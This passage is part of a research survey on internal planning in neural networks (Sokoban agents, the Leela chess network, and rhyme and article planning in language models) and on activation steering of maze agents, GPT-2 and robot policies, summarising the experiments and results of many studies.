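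*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. That description is reasonable for routes between boxes and targets, but the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes to the board that should make no difference can also change the route it chooses.

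### Predictions from the mechanism

If activations weaken slightly with each square, very long paths should fade before they are complete. This happened on boards much larger than the 10×10 boards used in training. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 let the network solve a 40×40 level it had failed. It also raised the size of the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15×15 to 25×25. Stronger scaling could make the activations chaotic. The researchers had used their account of the mechanism to predict which weights to change, and scaling all the weights worked less well.

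They also examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 labeled by hand in the original network. All four had weights that extended paths in both directions, and most had clear competition between directions. The automatic labels had an F1 score of only 73.7% against manual labels, but the mechanism clearly recurs across training runs. Bush and colleagues' symbolic agent also seems to search from both ends, so the mechanism does not seem to depend on pixel input.

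### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela has no repeated ticks. Without its external search program, it has to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

Jenner and colleagues tested about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook's move is the third.

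If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4, the third move's destination, should affect whether it plays the knight move, although neither the knight nor the pawn goes there. Replacing the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board tests this. At layer 10, doing so at the third move's destination reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from a square with no special role averaged only 0.55.

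One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights for each board. Zeroing only the weight between these two squares reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing all the others had a much smaller effect.

Other heads have attention patterns that match how one type of piece moves. A rook head, for example, attends along ranks and files. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of its destination square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect, which suggests that Leela uses the matching heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

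Finally, they trained a probe that compares pairs of squares. Given the destination $t_1$ of the first move, it scores each square $y$ as the destination of the third:

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1}) + c,$$

where $h_y$ contains the activations at square $y$, and training determines $U$, $V$ and $c$. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. A trained network also represents attacks and threats, though, and a probe might use these to work out a likely continuation. The patching and attention experiments are better evidence that Leela itself uses the third move.

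The choice of puzzles limits the conclusion. In 83% of them, compared with only 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

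*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the seventh being the player's fourth, counting the one about to be played. Probes on the chess network predicted the seventh move's destination better than probes on an untrained network, but much less accurately than they predicted the destinations of nearer moves. Patching the fifth move's destination had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others.

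The same layer-12 head also carried information back from later moves. It responded most strongly when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved, whether early or late in the sequence. The head mattered more in positions that led to checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in those that didn't. Leela therefore seems to reuse some components at different points in a move sequence, but which ones it uses seems to depend on the type of position.

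Search compares alternatives, so a network that follows only one line of moves is looking ahead but not searching. Cruz examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Comparing the lines would produce this effect, but so would two separate pattern detectors that each supported one move, since weakening one detector would make the other's move more probable. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

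The evidence for planning is stronger for the DRC than for Leela. Researchers can watch two of the DRC's routes compete, identify the weights responsible and remove them. These studies don't describe Leela's algorithm in that much detail, and Leela, a transformer with 109 million parameters, is much harder to trace by hand than the DRC, which has 96 channels.

### Correct moves that Leela does not play

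*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer of the chess network Leela ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The researchers read the top-ranked move at every layer using the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and passes the activations to the output stage. In nearly half of one set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

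Many layers each produce a move, so one of them could be correct by luck, and the researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The destination of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and the layer-12 head again carried information back to the destination of the first. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention component, so the final feed-forward component must have displaced it.

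The displaced moves tend to be bold. Of the correct lines, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of puzzles Leela chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which score features such as the safety of the king. For a feature $c$, the average change that Leela's move probabilities $\pi$ would produce is

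$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)],$$

where $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ the position after move $m$. Later layers gave more weight to safety and less to attack.

They then steered the network by changing its activations in the direction that most reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. With steering, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. They had not used any of these puzzles to choose the steering direction or strength. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that Leela had failed without steering, but failed 129 that Leela had solved.

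Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so in those cases it can't have recovered an answer that a later layer had displaced. It may have made Leela play more aggressively in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices and checks. The 71.7% result therefore supports the idea that a preference for safety displaces correct moves, but doesn't show that it did so in every recovered puzzle.

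Training on positions like the forgotten puzzles would have favoured the correct moves. When run on these puzzles, the search program that produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. The preference for safety probably came from ordinary games, where it usually helps. The last layer as a whole still raises Leela's playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268 Elo.

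These positions show that the third condition is a matter of degree. Removing information about the later moves lowers the correct move's probability further, so that information still affects the output, but other factors outweigh it. A researcher who predicted from the look-ahead mechanism that Leela would give checkmate would be wrong in these positions.

### From boards to first-person views

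Plans are unusually easy to look for in networks that play Sokoban and chess. Both games show the whole board and have fixed rules, so researchers can work out in advance which future moves a good plan should contain. The networks also have internal activations for each square, so researchers know where to look. Sokoban is especially suited to search from both ends, because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points. A network trained on a task without such landmarks might learn a different planning algorithm, or none.

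Bush and colleagues obtained preliminary probing results in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent, but the game is still a small grid seen from above. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Training in a complex game doesn't guarantee long-range plans. Bush describes the Craftax agent, for example, as having reflexes tied to particular goals.

The same tests are harder to run on a first-person agent such as VPT. When its camera turns, every object moves to a different part of the image. A path stored at fixed image positions would point to the wrong places after each turn, so the network would have to shift the path as the view changes or store it in coordinates tied to the world. A probe that reads one image position at a time might miss either kind of plan. VPT also can't see most of the landscape, so a good plan may be to explore, and exploration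 has no single correct route to use as a label.

Existing results from agents with a limited view meet only part of the definition. The decoder that predicted the ForageWorld agents' future positions may have relied on their current position, and the memories of Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents are evidence of a useful map but not of a route chosen in advance. Jucys and colleagues did not test VPT for a stored sequence of future actions. For a test comparable to the Sokoban experiments, researchers would have to decode such a sequence before the agent acts, change it, and show that the agent follows the new one through views it has not yet seen. Text involves no camera movement, and researchers can test language models for plans using rhymes, where a word at the end of a line may influence the words before it.

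## Planning in language models

A language model writing a rhyming couplet has to end the second line with a word that both rhymes and makes sense. It could choose that word early and write the line to fit it, or write most of the line first and then find a rhyme. The finished couplet may not show which happened, so researchers check whether the activations represent the word before the model writes it.

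### A planned word and the words before it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a language model is planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that

1. causes the model to produce that word or concept, at least two tokens ahead, and
2. causes it to produce words in between that prepare for it.

They call these forward planning and backward planning.

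Decoding a later word from a model's activations doesn't establish forward or backward planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model doesn't need to plan. Even a representation that causes a later word may not establish both kinds of planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", which later makes it write "Austin". But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

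Hanna and Ameisen also tested an earlier claim based on probes. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals the model would choose, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The probes may have relied on details of the story that make some animals more likely. The choice could also depend on earlier tokens, which the researchers left unchanged. But the words before the animal also showed little sign of preparation. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

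Hanna and Ameisen require a model to plan only one word, while the standard Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban requires a sequence of actions. Unlike Bush and colleagues, they also don't require the model to evaluate its plan, so it could meet their standard by settling on the first rhyme it finds. However, they explicitly require the model to work backwards from its goal, which the Sokoban standard does not.

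### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, continues it with "an". "An" is correct only if the next word begins with a vowel sound, as "accountant" does, so the choice depends on a word the model has not yet written.

To trace this choice, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to predict the output of one of the model's feed-forward layers from its input $h$, using a small number of active features:

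$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\tilde{h}'$ is the predicted output, and most entries of $z$ are zero. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can then calculate how much each active feature directly raises other features and the scores of possible next words. For the accountant prompt, the main steps are:

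1. The description activates features for "accountant" at the last word of the prompt.
2. These activate features that raise the scores of words beginning with "acc".
3. Both groups help to activate features that raise the score of "an".
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

Setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it had correctly done so before. Multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Multiplying random features did not help.

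Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning matters more when a model has to overcome its usual preference, which is for "a". Part of the difference could also come from the probability scale, as in the VPT ablations. Suppose that the default adds 2 to the log-odds of "a" and the planned word adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct article. With invented numbers like these, removing the plan would have very different effects:

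| Planned word | Correct article | Probability with plan | Probability without plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | an | 73% | 12% |
| Doctor | a | 99% | 88% |

The plan contributes equally in both rows, so a small effect on "a" does not mean that the model had no planned word.

The "accountant" features influence the score of "an" mostly through intermediate features, such as those for "an". Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while keeping all other features fixed, which blocked indirect effects, and the edits then had much less effect. The influence is therefore not mainly a direct effect of the two words often occurring together.

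Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen consider this unlikely because they found similar circuits for sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb. In both tasks, though, the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects.

### Larger Qwen-3 models plan more often

The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models chose "an" in some of the cases that required it, and the 14B model did so in over 80%. On the verb task, models below 8B mostly failed when the answer was "is", while the larger ones were always right.

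The small models could do the arithmetic. They wrote the correct number after either verb, even when this produced "there are 1 dog". But they had difficulty using the number before they had written it. The 4B and 8B models had planning features for "an", but far fewer were active in the cases they got wrong.

The ability also varied between tasks. On Spanish nouns, no model chose the feminine article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and the researchers found few planning features. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the following noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52.2% of cases, though the test used only ten sentences. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for different tasks rather than through one general mechanism.

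### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, planned a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were already active at the line break.

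When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, as backward planning requires. They also injected features for a chosen word in 25 poems, and the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases. In one poem they tried the edit at every token, and it worked only at the line break. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on the same model because its weights are private.

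Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it began most second lines with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending became active and caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads then brought forward features for its sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed". Activating the end-of-line detectors early made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words too soon. This circuit resembles retrieval more than planning, because the rhyme sound stays at the end of the first line until the heads retrieve it near the end of the second.

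To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The edit also changed words before the rhyme in the second line. To check whether these changes helped the model reach the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and edited lines, then let the model finish each while they continued to steer it. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed words did not make it more likely.

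A few couplets did contain features for a particular word shortly before it appeared, such as a "night" feature before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer sentences from children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase leading up to the word. But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the words before it.

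### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and describe planning as a universal mechanism. Their method needs no transcoder. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over first lines ending in each rhyme, subtracted one average from the other and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token.

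Adding this vector at the last word of the first line made nearly every model produce the new rhyme about as often as it normally produced the correct one. Adding it at the line break strongly affected only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Researchers tested backward planning by deleting the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete what was left. For example, the model might be given only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the earlier line ending in "brick", to see whether it would still finish with "trick". All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line made that rhyme more likely even without the first.

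This could happen without a plan if both lines share a topic. A couplet about birds, for example, is likely to end in "wing" and "sing". Steering helps address this objection, because lines the researchers steered towards a new rhyme pointed towards it about as strongly as unsteered lines pointed towards their own. But the steering vectors may also carry meaning, since many words ending in "-ight", such as "light" and "bright", are about the same subject. In one example, steering towards this ending changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". A stricter test would use a vector made from rhyming words with unrelated meanings.

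Individual words were harder to control than rhyme sounds. Steering between "light" and "night" changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, may require a larger model.

Their experiments on questions provide evidence beyond poetry. When they steered the models at the end of a question from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart", all 23 used "an" less and "a" more. In another test, they asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys remained when the answer was three. For one of the questions, steering towards an answer of one made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number separately from the verb.

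### A readable rhyme that most models do not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, directly compared the information probes could read from models with the information the models used. They asked models to complete couplets and trained linear probes to predict the final word of the second line. At the line break, about eight tokens before that word, the probes did much better than probes that looked equally far ahead in ordinary text. They also did better there than just after the second line had begun, by a margin that grew with model size in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B.

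Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. For instance, they replaced activations from a line ending in "fright" with those from the same line ending in "fear". One model then continued "and hoped that someone would appear".

At the line break, this worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the best layer redirected 63% of completions. Because the test used just five pairs of prompts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. Before about layer 30, patching the last word of the first line was more effective, but its effect then fell as that of the line break rose. In the other 13 models, patching the line break did almost nothing, even when the researchers replaced its activations in every layer:

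| Model | All layers at the last word | All layers at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing only the information these heads carried between those positions redirected 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the information at the line break at the best layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

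In the other models, the line break still encodes the rhyme, probably because that token also attends to the line's last word. Later tokens don't need this copy because they can attend to the word directly. Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't rely on the line break alone. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the last word, the model could still plan its rhyme well. Only blocking both seriously impaired its planning.

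### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues differ from Ma and Rui more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Both groups found that changing the last word's activations redirects the rhyme in many models, and that changing the activations at the line break also redirects it in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, the other model with a strong effect at the line break.

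They disagree about whether an effect at the last word is evidence of a plan. In the earliest layers, replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Any model that uses this word to find a rhyme would show an effect, even if it had not chosen an ending in advance. An effect at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, but the activations there could still carry only the sound to match and not a chosen word.

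Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, shows how much the position of an injected feature matters. Jacopin first presented the results on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Claude result. In one example, injecting a feature for "around" raised the word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at the final token of the prompt. The prompt already contained all of the last line except its final word, so there was nothing left to plan before the rhyme. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same injection has no effect at the line break in these models.

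| Study | Place of the edit | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | Line ends in the injected word | 70% of 25 poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | New rhyme, with earlier words that prepare for it | About 40% new rhymes, but no better preparation |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word or line break | New rhyme, with earlier words that point to it more than chance | Widespread at the last word, strong at the line break in two model sizes |
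| Ma and Rui | Last word or line break | New rhyme | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Each token of the prompt | Injected word comes next | Strongest at the final token in most cases |

The tests of backward planning also differ in how strong a hint they need. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight hint in the second line could raise the completion rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and tested whether the edited words made the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words did, so a weak hint could make no visible difference. Ma and Rui did not test backward planning, so their result for Gemma-3-27B shows where the model uses the rhyme but not whether it chooses earlier words to lead to it.

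Jacopin also reported that six methods that don't use transcoders, including steering vectors, failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. Maar and colleagues did redirect rhymes with steering vectors, in models as small as 1B parameters. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong place in the model or the wrong vector.

### One planned word and a path of moves

The best-supported plans in language models contain much less than those in the Sokoban network, whose path channels hold whole routes for several boxes. The "rabbit" plan specifies only the last word of the second line. The features for "rabbit" influenced the earlier words, but nobody has found the line stored in the activations as a sequence before the model writes it.

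There is also little evidence that language models compare plans and reject the worse one. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active, which could be two competing candidates for the rhyme. To show that the model compared them, researchers would have to find that it predicted how the line would turn out with each word and that these predictions determined which word it used. The competing routes in Sokoban are much more direct evidence that an agent compares plans.

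*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to answering this question by studying models trained to find paths. On short paths, the activations of models trained on next-token prediction contained 7.6 times as much information about a correct route the model did not take as about an unrelated decoy. On long paths, they contained 1.45 times as much. The models therefore represented more than the route they chose. But the other route would also have worked, so these measurements don't show whether models represent bad plans that they reject. They also don't show whether the model used the information.

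Longer plans may be hard to fit into one pass through a network. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested whether models could find a route through a graph without writing intermediate steps. Going from a small eight-layer transformer to GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, added only two steps to the depth of planning that models could discover. Scale did more to increase the number of branches they could handle. Small transformers can learn much deeper planning when training moves gradually from shallow to deep problems, so the limit depends on training as well as architecture.

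Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model does not have to continue from its error, as it would if it were trained by reward on its own output. However, reward cannot be essential for look-ahead, because Leela learned by imitating search results, which already reflected the consequences of moves in a way that ordinary text often does not.

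### Plans in written reasoning

Language models can also plan by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. Like the Sokoban network's repeated ticks, this gives the model more computation before it acts, but the intermediate results are in the text.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether a model's activations contain the answer before its written reasoning reaches it. They trained probes to predict the final answer from each point in the reasoning, across 12 tasks. One task asked whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. The models also did little better than chance when they had to answer without reasoning. These results suggest that the models worked out the answer as they wrote rather than beforehand.

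On easier questions, probes found a rough signal for the answer early. Xu and colleagues interpret this as pattern matching, because the signal became stable only near the end. Similarly, the activations of Arghal and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20B agent predicted its next move much better than a long sequence of moves.

Some decisions seem to come before the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function. Before the models had written any reasoning, linear probes could distinguish the two choices with scores above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the prompt lists the available tools, and sometimes there are none, so a probe might detect whether a suitable tool exists rather than what the model has decided. A baseline probe trained on a representation of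 the prompt from outside the model would help to separate these two possibilities.

Steering provides evidence that the direction affects whether a model calls a tool. Adding or subtracting the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool" reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, the model responded that it could not play the song. With steering, it responded that changing the volume was the correct action and set the volume to 100.

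The researchers calculated this vector from activations before the reasoning, but they also added it during the reasoning. The reversals therefore show that the direction can influence the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began reasoning. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt would test this better. *Therefore I am. I Think* also concerns a single yes-or-no choice, which a model might make without planning any of the steps that follow.

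*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the important computation happens in the activations, but it also treats probe results as merely predictive unless an intervention supports them. For a reasoning model, a convincing experiment would decode several future steps before the model writes them, replace one, and check whether the later steps adapt. The researchers would also have to keep the written text fixed up to that point so that the model could not read the new plan from its own written reasoning.

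## Steering behaviour by changing activations

Researchers often edit activations to learn what a network represents. For example, they have steered language models towards a different rhyme or an unsuitable tool. They also use edits to control behaviour. A useful edit has to work on new inputs and leave the model's other abilities intact.

The simplest steering vector is the difference between a network's activations for two inputs that differ in one respect. The subtraction cancels whatever the activations have in common. Any other difference between the inputs also ends up in the vector, so researchers either match the inputs closely or average over many pairs.

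### Two vectors from the maze network

A maze makes close matching easy because a researcher can remove the cheese and change nothing else. Mini and colleagues did this with the agent at its starting square:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{maze without cheese}).$$

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

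At the starting square, subtracting $v_{\text{cheese}}$ is guaranteed to have the same effect as removing the cheese, because it leaves exactly the activations for the maze without cheese and the later layers receive nothing else. The vector also works after the agent has moved, which is more informative. In the examples that Mini and colleagues examined, it worked in a different maze too if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to hide cheese at a particular place instead of reducing the agent's general tendency to seek cheese. In a few mazes, though, subtracting it did not have the same effect as removing the cheese.

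Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. This makes sense if the vector means "there is cheese here", because the cheese was already visible in the network's input.

To compute the top-right vector, the researchers altered the maze so that a path reached the extreme top right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. This is the order in their appendix; the formula in the main text reverses it, which fits the results less well. Adding the vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

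When the researchers combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They show this in an example but did not measure it over many mazes. Both edits favour the corner, so combining two vectors that pull the agent towards different places would be a harder test.

### From the maze to GPT-2

This method appears to have moved from the maze agent to language models, although the papers appeared in the reverse order. *Activation Addition*, in which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues steered language models, appeared in August 2023, and the maze paper followed in October. But the maze researchers had already published their results online in March, and the first results on GPT-2 XL followed in May. Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid worked on both projects. In one example, *Activation Addition* subtracts the activations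 for "Hate" from those for "Love". Adding the difference made GPT-2 XL continue "I hate you because" affectionately.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters steered language models before the maze work, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They optimised each vector until the model produced a chosen sentence, whereas the maze researchers only had to subtract activations.

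### Neurons for "slow" and "fast" in robot policies

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robots without comparing any runs. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. Because a VLA contains a language model, researchers can convert each $w_i$ into the words it makes most likely. Häon and colleagues picked neurons whose words concerned speed or height, then fixed their activations at a chosen value during the run.

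In ten simulated tasks, steering OpenVLA with groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons moved the robot's hand 28% further on average than steering it with "slow" neurons. This comparison doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the robot up or the "slow" neurons held it back.

The tests on a physical arm suggest the latter. Häon and colleagues trained a version of the vision-language-action model π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in speed or height, without mentioning the variation in the instructions. Steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements, and steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. Steering the "fast" neurons, the "high" neurons or randomly chosen ones had little effect. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than steering. As in the maze, steering worked in only one direction for both speed and height. Häon and colleagues suggest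 that the model may already treat its normal movement as fast and high.

In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements. At each step, the researchers calculated the movement the steered policy would have made and measured its size. The result therefore shows that steering changes individual predictions, not that a steered arm would finish the task more slowly.

### Adjusting the strength as the robot moves

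A fixed vector pushes equally hard whether or not the behaviour already needs correcting. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a linear probe to decide how hard to push. The probe, with weights $w$, gives an estimate $\hat{\xi}$ of a feature such as how high the robot will lift an object. If the estimate is below the lowest acceptable value $\xi_{\min}$, the controller makes the smallest change that brings it up to that value:

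$$h' = h + (\xi_{\min} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

For example, suppose $w = (0.3, 0.4)$, the estimate is 0.05 metres and the minimum is 0.20. Since $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 0.25$, the controller adds $(0.18, 0.24)$, which raises the estimate by 0.15. If the estimate is already at or above the minimum, the controller does nothing. The direction is the same each time, and only the strength changes. The formula guarantees the probe's new estimate, but the robot's behaviour might not match it.

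The researchers tested the controller on π0.5 and compared it with extra instructions and with Häon and colleagues' method:

| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Extra instruction | Chosen neurons | Probe-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
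| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The last three rows come from 50 runs per method on a physical robot. In the blender and oven tests, a run counted as successful if the robot handled the object it had chosen, so the 100% figures cover only the choice of object, not the rest of the task. π0.5 often goes to a familiar place regardless of which object is there. Swapping the fork and banana would show whether the vector represents the banana or its position.

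Steering with the chosen neurons was much less dependable. In another test, the robot had to keep its lift below 10 cm or above 20 cm. Steering with them met the 10 cm limit in about 74% of runs and the 20 cm limit in none. The probe-based controller did much better across the two limits, but so did simply restricting the commanded movement. Steering is more useful for preferences that are hard to express as limits on the arm's position, such as which object to pick up.

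Swann and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, also steered π0.5. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features, rather than choosing them in advance, and then tested the features by adding or removing them.

### When a fixed vector does harm

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed steering vector with one whose strength adapts. World action models are robot policies that predict future video as well as movements. They disturbed the input by tilting the camera, moving the gripper's starting position or adding noise to the image. The researchers then subtracted activations for disturbed inputs from those for normal inputs and used the average difference to push the model back towards normal.

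The adaptive method measures how far the current activations are from the desired level along this direction. It then calculates a correction at each layer, accounting for how later layers will transform it and penalising large changes.

| Model and disturbance | Success, unsteered | Fixed vector | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
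| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |

In LingBot-VA, the fixed vector made the robot fail more often. Adaptive steering avoided most of this harm but had no clear benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected steering to work poorly in this model because its activations for normal and disturbed inputs overlapped heavily. In Cosmos-Policy, a plane easily separated the two groups after the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions.

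The comparison between models is not entirely even, because the researchers chose groups of tasks that shared a representation of the disturbance in Cosmos-Policy, then used the same groups for LingBot-VA, where they had found no such groups. But the overlap in representations also helped predict how well steering worked across individual tasks, so it may be a useful check before steering a robot.

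### Steering towards successful runs

The previous methods need someone to specify what should change, such as the height of a lift. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, needed only to know which runs had succeeded. Subtracting the average activations of failed runs from those of successful ones would give a single direction. They instead used a conceptor, a matrix that keeps directions in which activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. If the variance along one direction is $\lambda$, the conceptor multiplies activations in that direction by

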